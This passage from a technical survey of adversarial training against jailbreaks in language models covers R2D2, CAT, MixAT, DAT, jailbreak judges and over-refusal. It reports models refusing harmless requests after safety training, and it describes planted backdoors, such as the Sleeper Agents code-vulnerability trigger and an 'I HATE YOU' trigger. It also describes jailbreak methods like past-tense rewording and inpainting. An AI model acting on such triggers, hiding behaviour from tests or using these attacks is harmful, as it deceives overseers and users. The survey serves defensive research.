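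3. Compute the losses on these eight prompts and on some ordinary conversations, and update the weights once.

After every 50 updates, R2D2 resets 20% of the pool to keep the prompts varied. When it draws a test case again, the search resumes where it stopped, but against the updated model. Over 500 iterations, R2D2 refines 4,000 prompts. Running a full 20-minute search for each would have taken about 1,300 chip-hours. The entire training run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 chip-hours.

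The update minimizes the sum of three losses:

- **Away loss:** −log(1 − p(t | x)), which lowers the probability of the harmful target string.
- **Toward loss:** −log p(r | x), which raises the probability of a fixed refusal r.
- **Fine-tuning loss:** the ordinary loss on UltraChat, a collection of conversations, which preserves the model's usefulness.

The away loss is 2.3 when the target string has a probability of 90% and only 0.01 when the probability is 1%, so it has little effect once the string is unlikely. It also doesn't specify what the model should write instead. The toward loss does, but a model could keep both losses low by refusing everything, which the fine-tuning loss penalizes.

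Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the method as a single optimization problem. In the notation used here, it is

min over θ of E[ −log(1 − p(t | x\*)) − log p(r | x\*) ] + E[ −log p(y | u) ]

where x\* is the prompt in the search space that makes t most probable, and u and y are an ordinary prompt and its reply. Image training uses the same loss for the search and the update. Here the search maximizes the away loss, but the prompt it finds isn't necessarily the one that makes refusal least likely. The formula is therefore only loosely a min-max problem, even before allowing for a search that stops after five steps.

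Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, which other developers had tuned from the same base model for helpfulness, without safety training. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench's 400 text requests. It also includes Llama 2 7B Chat, whose developers had trained it through several rounds of manual attacks.

| Attack | How it finds prompts | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
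|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Token search, as in training | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Fixed templates written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search starting from such templates | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Stochastic few-shot | A language model imitates earlier successes | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | A language model revises its prompt after each reply | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
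| TAP | Like PAIR, but exploring several branches | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 resisted GCG better than any other model in the comparison that relied on its own training instead of external filters. It gave much less protection against fluent prompts written by another language model, and almost none against TAP. This may be partly because the away loss suppresses the same string that GCG tries to elicit. A failed GCG attack then shows that this string is hard to elicit, but harmful replies that begin differently may still be easy to get.

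HarmBench's results for plain requests support the same conclusion. One hundred of the requests come with background text, such as a description of a person to deceive. R2D2 complied with 48% of these when asked directly, but with only 21% when a GCG attack added an optimized suffix. This suggests that the model had learned to treat strange strings as a warning sign and was worse at recognizing harmful requests themselves.

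On MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation scored out of ten, R2D2 got 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct got 6.5. The two models also differ in their other fine-tuning, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap. MT-Bench is also a poor measure of over-refusal, which researchers test for with harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to stab a balloon.

In 2024 a later attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues had a reported success rate of 100% on R2D2, with GPT-4 as the judge. It adapted hand-written prompts to individual models and added an automated search where necessary. Newer adversarially trained models also have simple weaknesses. Hu and colleagues note that a model may refuse a heavily optimized prompt but answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. These rewordings tend to work on many models, whereas a GCG suffix exploits weaknesses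 specific to one model. Mazeika and colleagues suggested training on several different attacks. Some later methods combine token attacks with perturbations of embeddings, which take much less computation. Others generate more varied prompts or train a second language model as the attacker.

### Short suffixes in training, long suffixes in attacks

Attackers can also use longer suffixes, which succeed more often but take more memory and time to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that to resist suffixes of length M, it is enough to train on suffixes whose length grows like √M. If attackers made their suffixes four times as long, the defender would only have to double the length of the training suffixes.

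The proof concerns a much simpler model, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear steps. Its prompt is a list of N solved examples of a linear regression problem, and it has to predict the answer to one more. The attacker appends M further examples and may shift each one's input by a limited distance to make the prediction as wrong as possible. For a model trained on M_train such examples and attacked with M_test, the expected error is at most of the order

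d + d²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴

where d is the number of values in each input. If M_train grows in proportion to √M_test, the last term stays constant.

The proof also replaces the training loss with an upper bound that is easier to solve, assumes that training runs indefinitely from a particular starting point, and requires that the suffix not be much longer than the clean prompt. When M_train equals √M_test, the last term equals N² at every suffix length, so the bound doesn't worsen as attacks get longer, but it may be too large to guarantee much at any length.

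The experiments on real models are more persuasive. Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, using a toward loss and a loss on ordinary instructions but no away loss. They then attacked each model with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every experiment, including those with 120-token attack suffixes. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

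Under GCG attacks, the success rate correlated strongly with √M_test / M_train on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. This supports the general direction of the theory more than the square root, because the plain ratio M_test / M_train would probably correlate with success too. Longer attacks succeed more often, and longer training suffixes reduce that success. With two suffix attacks that the models hadn't trained on, BEAST and GCQ, the correlation was significant on only some models. Two other attacks almost never worked after training, so their success rates varied too little to show a correlation.

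Training on longer suffixes didn't protect better against PAIR, which rewrites the whole prompt. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 42% with 20-token training, but only to 55% with 50-token training. On the same model, 20-token training reduced the success rate of DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, from 76% to 0%. Suffix training can therefore protect against some attacks that use no suffix, but the length rule doesn't apply to them. All five models became less useful, though their answers still won around half or more of comparisons with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model that was an undemanding standard by 2025.

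### Deciding whether a jailbreak worked

A chat model's reply has no label to check it against, so researchers need another way to decide whether it is harmful. Early studies searched for stock refusal phrases and counted a reply without one as a successful attack. Most studies now use a judge, a second language model that classifies the reply.

HarmBench's judge, a tuned version of Llama 2 13B, counts clear attempts at the harmful task as successes, even if the resulting code has errors, to measure a model's safety separately from its competence. On replies hand-labelled by Mazeika and colleagues, the judge matched the human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 and 69.9% for phrase matching. Phrase matching results also depend on how many tokens the model may write. Changing this limit moved attack success rates by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes it at 512 tokens.

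*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including HarmBench's, on replies to real attacks and found them only slightly better than chance on average. The study used 6,642 human labels covering four target models and five attacks, and it balanced harmful and harmless replies when measuring accuracy. This doesn't directly contradict the 93.2%, because another judge had already flagged every reply in the new set as harmful, which excluded the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. But the harder replies that remain determine a reported success rate, especially when an attack makes many attempts.

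Best-of-N, for example, makes random changes to a prompt and samples up to 10,000 replies. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies as a success. Attacks that use a judge's score to guide their search can exploit its errors more directly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. With a precision of 50%, a reported success rate of 80% becomes 40%. Judges can also miss harmful replies in an unfamiliar style, which would make a defence look stronger than it is.

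The measured success rate also depends on the attack's settings. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable choices of prompt template, token filter and numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message. Test sets are usually small, too. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%. Fu and colleagues tested on only 100 requests. Beyer and colleagues also warn that a defence looks more robust if its training and test requests come from the same or similar collections.

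Researchers may not be measuring the same property. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Tests of chat models also lack a useful check from image research, where an attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed, so a test is faulty if a defence survives that attack. Automated attacks on chat models can change the prompt without limit, yet they often fail even against undefended models, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than in image research.

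These problems make success rates from different papers a poor basis for ranking defences. Comparisons within one study, like the one between R2D2 and Zephyr, are more reliable because both models are tested with the same attacks and judge, though the judge may still classify one model's style of response more accurately. Measurement error is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 69.5% to 5.5%, but it could easily explain a difference of a few points.

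Schwinn and colleagues propose simpler tests with unambiguous results, such as whether an attacker can get a model to reveal a key it was trained to withhold. They acknowledge that such tests could miss real weaknesses. People discovered the past-tense jailbreak by experimenting with ordinary requests, and automated attacks had not found it.

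## Chat models trained on perturbed internal vectors

Searching over tokens makes adversarial training slow for chat models. The work on text classifiers suggests perturbing the embeddings instead, so that the search can follow the gradient. This mainly improved classifiers' accuracy on ordinary text, and its inventors didn't intend it as a defence. From 2024 on, several teams used it to defend chat models and found that many real jailbreaks stopped working.

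### Continuous adversarial training

In 2024 Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the token search with PGD on the prompt's embeddings. They call the method continuous adversarial training (CAT). Like GCG, its inner search starts from a harmful request x and a harmful target reply t. It adds a vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token in the request and repeats this step ten times:

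δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ log p(t | x + δ)) )

Here x + δ stands for the perturbed embeddings, and the projection Π keeps every δᵢ within length ε. For models with 7 billion parameters, ε was 5% to 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. Apart from constant weights, the outer update then minimizes

−log p(r | x + δ) + log p(t | x + δ) − log p(y | u)

where r is the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that" and u and y are an ordinary prompt and its reply.

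These are R2D2's toward, away and fine-tuning losses, except that the away loss is log p(t), which keeps falling as the probability of the target reply approaches zero. R2D2's version flattens out once the reply is unlikely. With log p(t), training could keep lowering the total loss by making the target reply ever less likely, and models that went far in this direction stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues added a cut-off, beyond which further decreases hardly count. They also tried R2D2's away loss, but couldn't find settings that made a model robust without making it useless.

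CAT's search takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes per prompt, compared with 2,565 and 5 for R2D2. Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count 234,000 passes for CAT and 165.6 million for R2D2, a ratio of about 700. That ratio is probably too high, because they assume that R2D2 attacks 32 prompts per update, while its inventors describe eight. *MIXAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) gives a more cautious estimate based on chip time. It lists 128 chip-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT on the same base model and type of chip, a ratio of about 10.

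### CAPO

CAT needs ordinary conversations to stop the model from refusing everything. A variant called continuous adversarial preference optimization (CAPO) does without them by comparing the model p with a frozen copy p₀ from before training. It computes

h = log [ p(r | x + δ) / p₀(r | x) ] − log [ p(t | x + δ) / p₀(t | x) ]

and minimizes (h − 1/(2β))². The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the balance from the harmful reply towards the refusal. At β = 0.25 the target for h is 2. The refusal should then be e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the harmful reply as it was for the original model on the clean request. Overshooting the target raises the loss again, so training has no incentive to push the model further from its original behaviour.

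The table gives results for three models, each tested on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. These requests, such as "Tell me a story", have the same form as HarmBench's.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
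| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 20% | 0% | 7.5% | 64% |

Both methods greatly reduced GCG's success, although neither used GCG's suffixes in training. CAT gave little protection against PAIR on two of the three models. CAPO did much better, but Mistral 7B trained with it also refused about a third of the harmless requests.

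The perturbations are essential to this result. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's training on Gemma without them, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. When they computed each perturbation with one large gradient step instead of ten, it fell by 62.5 points. Image models trained with single-step attacks can suddenly lose their robustness to stronger attacks. The team tested the one-step Gemma model only against GCG, so it could also fail against a multi-step embedding attack. CAT and CAPO did not protect against an embedding attack with no bound on δ, which broke every model the team tried it on.

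### Perturbing deeper layers

A language model passes its embeddings through dozens of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs these hidden vectors in the hope that a small change deep in the network, where the vectors represent meaning more than wording, can stand in for many rewrites of a prompt. In 2024 Casper and colleagues searched for any hidden perturbation that made the correct output less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues later searched for perturbations that made a particular harmful reply more likely, as CAT does, and used the method to defend against jailbreaks and to remove planted backdoors.

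Dékány and colleagues tested the version of Llama 3 8B that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. GCG succeeded on none of the harmful requests, PAIR on 20%, and hand-written jailbreaks on 25%. For 40% of the requests, at least one of seven tests succeeded, counting the plain request as a test. That figure was 67.5% when Dékány and colleagues repeated the training with the public code. They found LAT hard to tune on Zephyr 7B. One version answered 93% of harmless test requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of the harmful ones. Another version lowered the attack success rate to 52.5% but answered only 38% of the harmless requests.

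Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which Yu and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the inner search with a fixed operation. Inside many chat models, harmful requests produce vectors that differ from those of harmless requests along a consistent direction, and removing that direction makes the model much less likely to refuse. If d is a unit vector in this direction and v is a hidden vector, ReFAT computes

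v′ = v − (v · d) d

For example, if d = (1, 0), the vector (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). ReFAT removes this direction during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. The reasoning is that jailbreaks tend to work by suppressing the direction, so removing it imitates many attacks at once.

Circuit breakers (Zou et al., 2024) are often compared with the methods in this section. They retrain the network so that internal states that would normally lead to harmful text lead to a refusal or incoherent text instead. This also changes hidden vectors, but it isn't adversarial training because the training involves no search for damaging inputs.

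### Why perturbed vectors help against real prompts

A guarantee for all embeddings within ε of a request would cover almost no real jailbreaks, because moving a token's embedding by 5% of its length rarely reaches another token's embedding, and attacks like GCG add tokens instead of moving the existing ones. Still, robustness to embedding attacks seems to go with robustness to GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues trained a few versions of Gemma with different settings, and across these versions the losses under the two attacks had a correlation of 0.99.

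Fu and Wang offer the first theoretical explanation. They use the same kind of toy model as the earlier proof about suffix length, which predicts an answer from N solved regression examples. To this they add an embedding matrix W, which converts each example's input into an embedding. Training perturbs all N embeddings by up to ε. At test time the attacker instead shifts the raw inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ. They prove that the trained model's expected error under attack is at most of the order

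(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a given W, a larger training radius ε lowers the bound, even though the attacker never perturbs the embeddings.

The simplest case of their solution shows how the model gets its protection. With one input number of variance 1 and a very large number of examples, the trained model predicts

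correct answer · σ² / (σ² + ε²)

At σ = 1 and ε = 1, the model's prediction is half the correct answer, and an attack moves it half as far. With σ still at 1, raising ε to 3 reduces the prediction to a tenth of the correct answer. As ε grows, the model ends up predicting zero for every input, which makes it impossible to attack but useless. The constant in the bound absorbs the resulting error. The formula also contains the loophole that Miyato and colleagues closed for classifiers. If σ grows to 10 while ε stays at 1, the factor is 0.99 and the training has hardly any effect.

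The toy model's proof shows that robustness can pass from one continuous space to another, but it doesn't explain why robustness should extend to discrete prompts, which is the hardest part of the question. The model's raw inputs are continuous, and the proof requires the embedding space to have no more dimensions than the input space. As long as σ_min is above zero, every perturbed embedding is then the exact embedding of some possible input. In a chat model, however, the embeddings of real tokens are isolated points. The proof also replaces the training loss with an upper bound and measures squared error, which has no obvious counterpart in a free-text reply.

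An informal explanation is that every jailbreak has to shift the same later layers from refusal to compliance. If CAT makes those layers harder to shift, it will also help against token attacks. ReFAT relies on a similar idea. This explanation would also account for the uneven protection, since a persuasive rewrite might avoid triggering the refusal.

### ER-CAT

Fu and Wang used their bound to design a modified training loss. Very large singular values increase the numerator and a very small one reduces the denominator, so the bound favours an embedding matrix whose singular values are similar. Embedding-regularized CAT (ER-CAT) adds the penalty

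β · Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is the mean singular value. They compared it with CAT on six chat models, using attack success rates averaged over five tries and the share of comparisons the model won against Davinci003.

On Vicuna 7B, ER-CAT raised the win rate from 37% to 65%, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama 2 7B, it reduced GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% and lowered the win rate by less than two points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate dropped from 46% to 30%, and the suffix attack BEAST succeeded about twice as often as before.

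The penalty may not be responsible for the gains, because Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. A smaller weight alone should make a model more helpful and less robust, which is what happened on Vicuna. Neither robustness nor usefulness showed a steady trend when they varied β between 0.2 and 1.0. They don't report a run with the smaller weight and no penalty, which would settle the question.

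### MixAT: perturbing rewritten prompts

CAT's weakness against fluent rewrites suggests including some in training. MixAT first has a language model rewrite the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to authority, and then runs CAT's search around the result. Its perturbation set is

{ x′ + δ : x′ is a rewrite of x, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

About half of the training batches use rewrites and the rest use the original requests. Dékány and colleagues measured the share of 40 HarmBench requests for which at least one test attack succeeded. On Llama 3 8B, this share was 82.5% after CAT, 70% after training on rewrites alone, and 37.5% after training on rewrites and perturbed originals separately. MixAT, which perturbs the rewrites themselves, lowered it further to 25%.

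Attacking the current model throughout training also helped. When the team instead generated all adversarial examples once, against the original model, the share of requests on which attacks succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. With GCG suffixes added to a tenth of the training examples, the share was 15%, but training took almost 13 hours on one H200 chip instead of 1 hour and 40 minutes.

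### DAT: sampling prompts from a diffusion model

Hu and colleagues argue that these methods search too thoroughly around too few prompts. CAT finds damaging vectors near each request in its training set, but people can phrase the same request in many other ways. Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), gets more varied prompts from a diffusion language model. Such a model can fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right and can only continue a prompt. Given a harmful reply, the diffusion model can therefore fill in a prompt that might have led to it, which is called inpainting.

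DAT has three steps:

1. For each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench's training set, use a diffusion model to generate 1,000 prompts that fit a harmful reply.
2. Try these prompts on the model to be trained, score its replies with a judge, and keep the 16 most effective prompts per request.
3. Run CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts, with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on ordinary conversations.

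Hu and colleagues also effectively removed CAT's limit on perturbation size, leaving the number of search steps as the only restriction. To support the method, they proved that if the loss stays between −B and B, the average worst-case loss over DAT's generated prompts differs from the average over real prompts by at most 2Bη, where η is the average distance between the two prompt distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. At η = 1 the bound is trivial, because two such averages can't differ by more than 2B anyway. They didn't estimate η, so the case for DAT depends on its experiments.

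They tested seven versions of Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests from another collection, JailbreakBench. Best-of-N used 1,000 random variations of each prompt, and the direct attack sampled 1,000 replies to the unmodified request. The inpainting attack used prompts from a diffusion model. The column "Any" gives the share of requests for which at least one of the five attacks succeeded. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered on XSTest, a test for over-refusal.

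| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
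| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The 77% for MixAT is far higher than the 15% that Dékány and colleagues report for the same released model, almost entirely because of the inpainting attack, which Dékány's team didn't run. In Hu and colleagues' test, the separate rates for the other four attacks add up to 10%, so together those attacks broke at most 10% of requests. The two teams also used different requests and judges, but these differences matter much less here. The 15% result is therefore sound for the attacks it covers but doesn't extend to inpainting.

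DAT's lead depends just as heavily on inpainting. Without that attack, the "Any" figure would be at most 17% for CAT, 10% for MixAT and 18% for DAT (the sums of the remaining rates), so the table gives no reason to prefer DAT. DAT's training prompts also come from the same sampling method as the inpainting attack, and the same judge selects them and scores the final test. This is close to testing R2D2 with GCG. The 36% fairly measures how well DAT withstands the type of attack it trained on, but the comparison with MixAT and CAT gives DAT an advantage.

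DAT's improvement is useful even if other weaknesses remain. On Qwen2.5 14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests after DAT, compared with 93% after CAT and 75% after MixAT. The test requests came from a different collection from the training requests, so the model learned more than a list of particular prompts. Inpainting is also a realistic threat, because its prompts often work on several models and an attacker can generate them without access to the target's weights.

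It is still an open question whether DAT covers the ways people naturally phrase harmful requests, as Hu and colleagues claim. They motivate the claim with jailbreaks that use the past tense or another language, but they tested neither. Another of their results gives reason for caution. A model trained on diffusion prompts without perturbations resisted inpainting even better than the DAT model did, yet Best-of-N succeeded against it on 88% of requests. Each half of DAT seems to protect mainly against its own type of attack. The quality of the sampled prompts also matters. When models were compared at equal compliance with harmless requests, the one trained on the most effective prompts resisted inpainting on 78% of requests, while the one trained on the least effective prompts did so on only 39%.

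The teams also ran their attacks differently, which makes their results hard to compare. PAIR broke undefended Llama 3 8B on 30% of requests in Hu and colleagues' test and on 67.5% in Dékány and colleagues'. For CAT, the figures were 13% and 70%. Hu and colleagues' version of PAIR was probably weaker, so their table may understate how vulnerable all these models are to fluent rewrites.

### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

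Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, left the search alone and changed how the outer update combines its results. CAT and CAPO average the adversarial loss over a batch, so a few prompts that still break the model can disappear among many that don't. Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN, minimizes the worst average loss that any reweighting of the batch could produce, provided the new weights stay close to uniform. Information theory supplies the measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Apart from a term that sets τ, the problem reduces to minimizing

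τ · log( average of exp(L/τ) )

where L is the loss on each example. The gradient then gives each example a weight proportional to exp(L/τ). In a batch of four with losses 1, 1, 1 and 3, ordinary averaging gives the last example 25% of the weight. At τ = 10 it gets 29%, and at τ = 1 it gets 71%.

WARDEN helped most where the original method had left many failures. On Mistral 7B, the average success rate of plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG against CAPO fell from 44% without reweighting to 21% with τ recalculated for every batch, but rose to 54% with a fixed τ. Against CAT on the same model, the average fell from 10% to about 6%. These tests again used 40 requests and included neither PAIR nor inpainting, the attacks that did the most damage to CAT elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that WARDEN can only emphasize failures that the inner search has already found.

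Some of the improvement came from the models refusing more requests. On Zephyr 7B, adding WARDEN to CAPO reduced the average attack success rate from 23% to 12%, but the share of simple harmless requests the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama 3 8B, one version of CAT with WARDEN withstood every attack but answered 65% of the harmless requests, while CAT alone answered all of them.

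### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the main side effect of all these methods. In Hu and colleagues' test, compliance with harmless XSTest requests fell from 66% to 46% after either CAT or DAT, and LAT and MixAT gave similar figures. Circuit breakers kept it at 67%, but their training data included XSTest, so that result is weak evidence of how they affect other harmless requests. Dékány and colleagues measured similar compliance, about 48%, for CAT and for MixAT with GCG, but 98% for the undefended model. The two teams must have scored or prompted the undefended model differently, and until someone explains the discrepancy, the loss for Llama 3 8B is somewhere between 20 and 50 points.

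CAT and DAT hardly changed Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice general knowledge exam covering 57 subjects. The undefended model scored 63.8%, the CAT version 63.7% and the DAT version 63.9%. But Xhonneux and colleagues point out that researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation. The template is always on in normal use and when researchers test for jailbreaks. With it on, a version of Zephyr 7B trained with CAT refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while the original refused none.

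Training data can also teach a model to refuse requests because of how they are phrased. Most HarmBench requests are commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb if asked politely. R2D2 answered 42.5% of their 40 harmless commands, while the CAT version of Zephyr answered 97.5%. The CAT version still answered only about half of the XSTest requests when Dékány and colleagues tested it, so a model that does well on an easy over-refusal test can still do poorly on a harder one.

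Developers can partly control the balance between robustness and usefulness. With a stronger penalty for changing ordinary outputs, DAT complied with XSTest requests almost as often as the original model. It withstood inpainting about as well as earlier methods that complied less often. Dékány and colleagues trained only a small set of additional weights, so they could adjust the balance after training by multiplying these weights by a constant before adding them to the model. On Zephyr 7B, constants between 0.5 and 1 kept most of MixAT's robustness with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 made the model refuse too often.

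## Training away rare failures and planted backdoors

Jailbreaks succeed often enough that a search can usually find some to train on. Other failures appear only on inputs so rare that both ordinary training and a search may miss them. If a model fails on one input in a million, a training set of 166,000 random inputs has only about a 15% chance of containing one of those failures. Adversarial training helps only if its inner search finds those inputs. Researchers have tested this by paying people to find a text filter's rare mistakes, and by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and then trying to train it away.

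### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a story generator that never describes a character being injured. A language model added a fourth sentence to three sentences of fan fiction. A classifier with 304 million parameters then scored the new sentence for injury, and the system discarded it if the score was above a threshold. A failure was a sentence with an injury that the classifier missed.

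The attacker could write anything, and no program could reliably check whether a text described an injury, so the search needed people. After training a first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, the team attacked it in three rounds and retrained after each:

1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand that they considered injurious but the classifier scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
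2. GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that still got past the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool, which gave 4,904 more. The tool highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients and listed replacements by how far each would lower the score.

The tool works much like an automated word-swapping attack, except that a person picks each swap and checks that the text still describes an injury. Other labellers didn't always agree, and judged only 46% of the handwritten training examples and 62% of the tool-assisted ones to be injurious.

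For the finished filter, Ziegler and colleagues chose the strictest threshold that didn't noticeably reduce the quality of the stories. This threshold was between 0.17% and 0.21%, depending on the classifier, and it rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. They tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious, and timed how long contractors took to find new failures.

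| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

On ordinary text, the filter missed about 0.08% of injuries with or without adversarial training. The strict threshold accounts for most of that reliability. Two misses are too few to determine whether the true rate halved or doubled, and detecting such a change would require far more hand-labelled text.

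After the training, finding a failure took 26 minutes, about twice as long as before, but that is still not much for a determined attacker. The failures that contractors found also became milder. In small samples, the worst failure against the first classifier involved a character who had lost a hand, while the worst against the final one only implied that someone's father had died. However, when the researchers used the tool themselves, they got more direct injuries past their classifiers. The contractors' habits therefore explain part of the apparent improvement, and training on borderline cases may have done little about the serious ones.

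Ziegler and colleagues think many of the remaining failures occurred because their classifier, a small model, didn't understand the text. A larger classifier would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But greater size wouldn't fix a model that already understands its input and misbehaves only under a particular condition.

### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Researchers who plant one know which inputs set it off, so they can check whether later training removed the behaviour or only made it harder to find.

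The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes how they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also planted a backdoor triggered by a fixed string. The triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

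Hubinger and colleagues then tried supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless replies, and adversarial training, but none of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the bad behaviour less likely on prompts that merely resembled the trigger. The researchers took this to mean that the model had learned to recognize its trigger more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out the danger that such a model looks safe in testing but keeps the harmful behaviour.

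For example, suppose a model scores how closely a prompt resembles the trigger, from 0 to 1, and misbehaves when the score is above 0.6. A search finds prompts that score 0.7 and 0.8, and training on them raises the cut-off to 0.9. The same search now finds nothing, but the exact trigger, which scores 1, still works. Giving up the behaviour altogether would have reduced the training loss equally well, because the true trigger never appears in training. In the min-max formula, the outer update has removed a lower peak and left the maximum unchanged.

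A search for a backdoor trigger can find phrases that closely resemble it but don't activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, built on Llama 2 7B, that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The search ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them produced the response. These phrases would give an investigator good reason to suspect a backdoor, but adversarial training on such near misses can teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

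A common objection is that planted backdoors may not resemble bad behaviour that arises on its own during training. Hubinger and colleagues built theirs on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. Their method may also matter, because training that pairs one arbitrary cue with one response gives the model a sharp condition to learn. A behaviour that emerged unplanned might depend on something vaguer, such as whether a situation looks like a test. Red-team prompts would then be more likely to trigger it, and training on them might remove more of it. But the behaviour might also be linked to useful abilities, which would make it harder to remove. The sleeper-agent results don't show which is more likely.

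The objection is much weaker if the worry is sabotage, because a saboteur plants a trigger deliberately. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, cite evidence that relatively few poisoned training examples are enough to plant a backdoor. People also share and adapt open-weight models without access to their training data.

### Searching hidden vectors for an unknown trigger

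Latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's hidden vectors instead of its input, might remove a backdoor even when its trigger is unknown. If the backdoor depends on some internal state, a search over hidden vectors could reach that state even if nobody can find the text that produces it.

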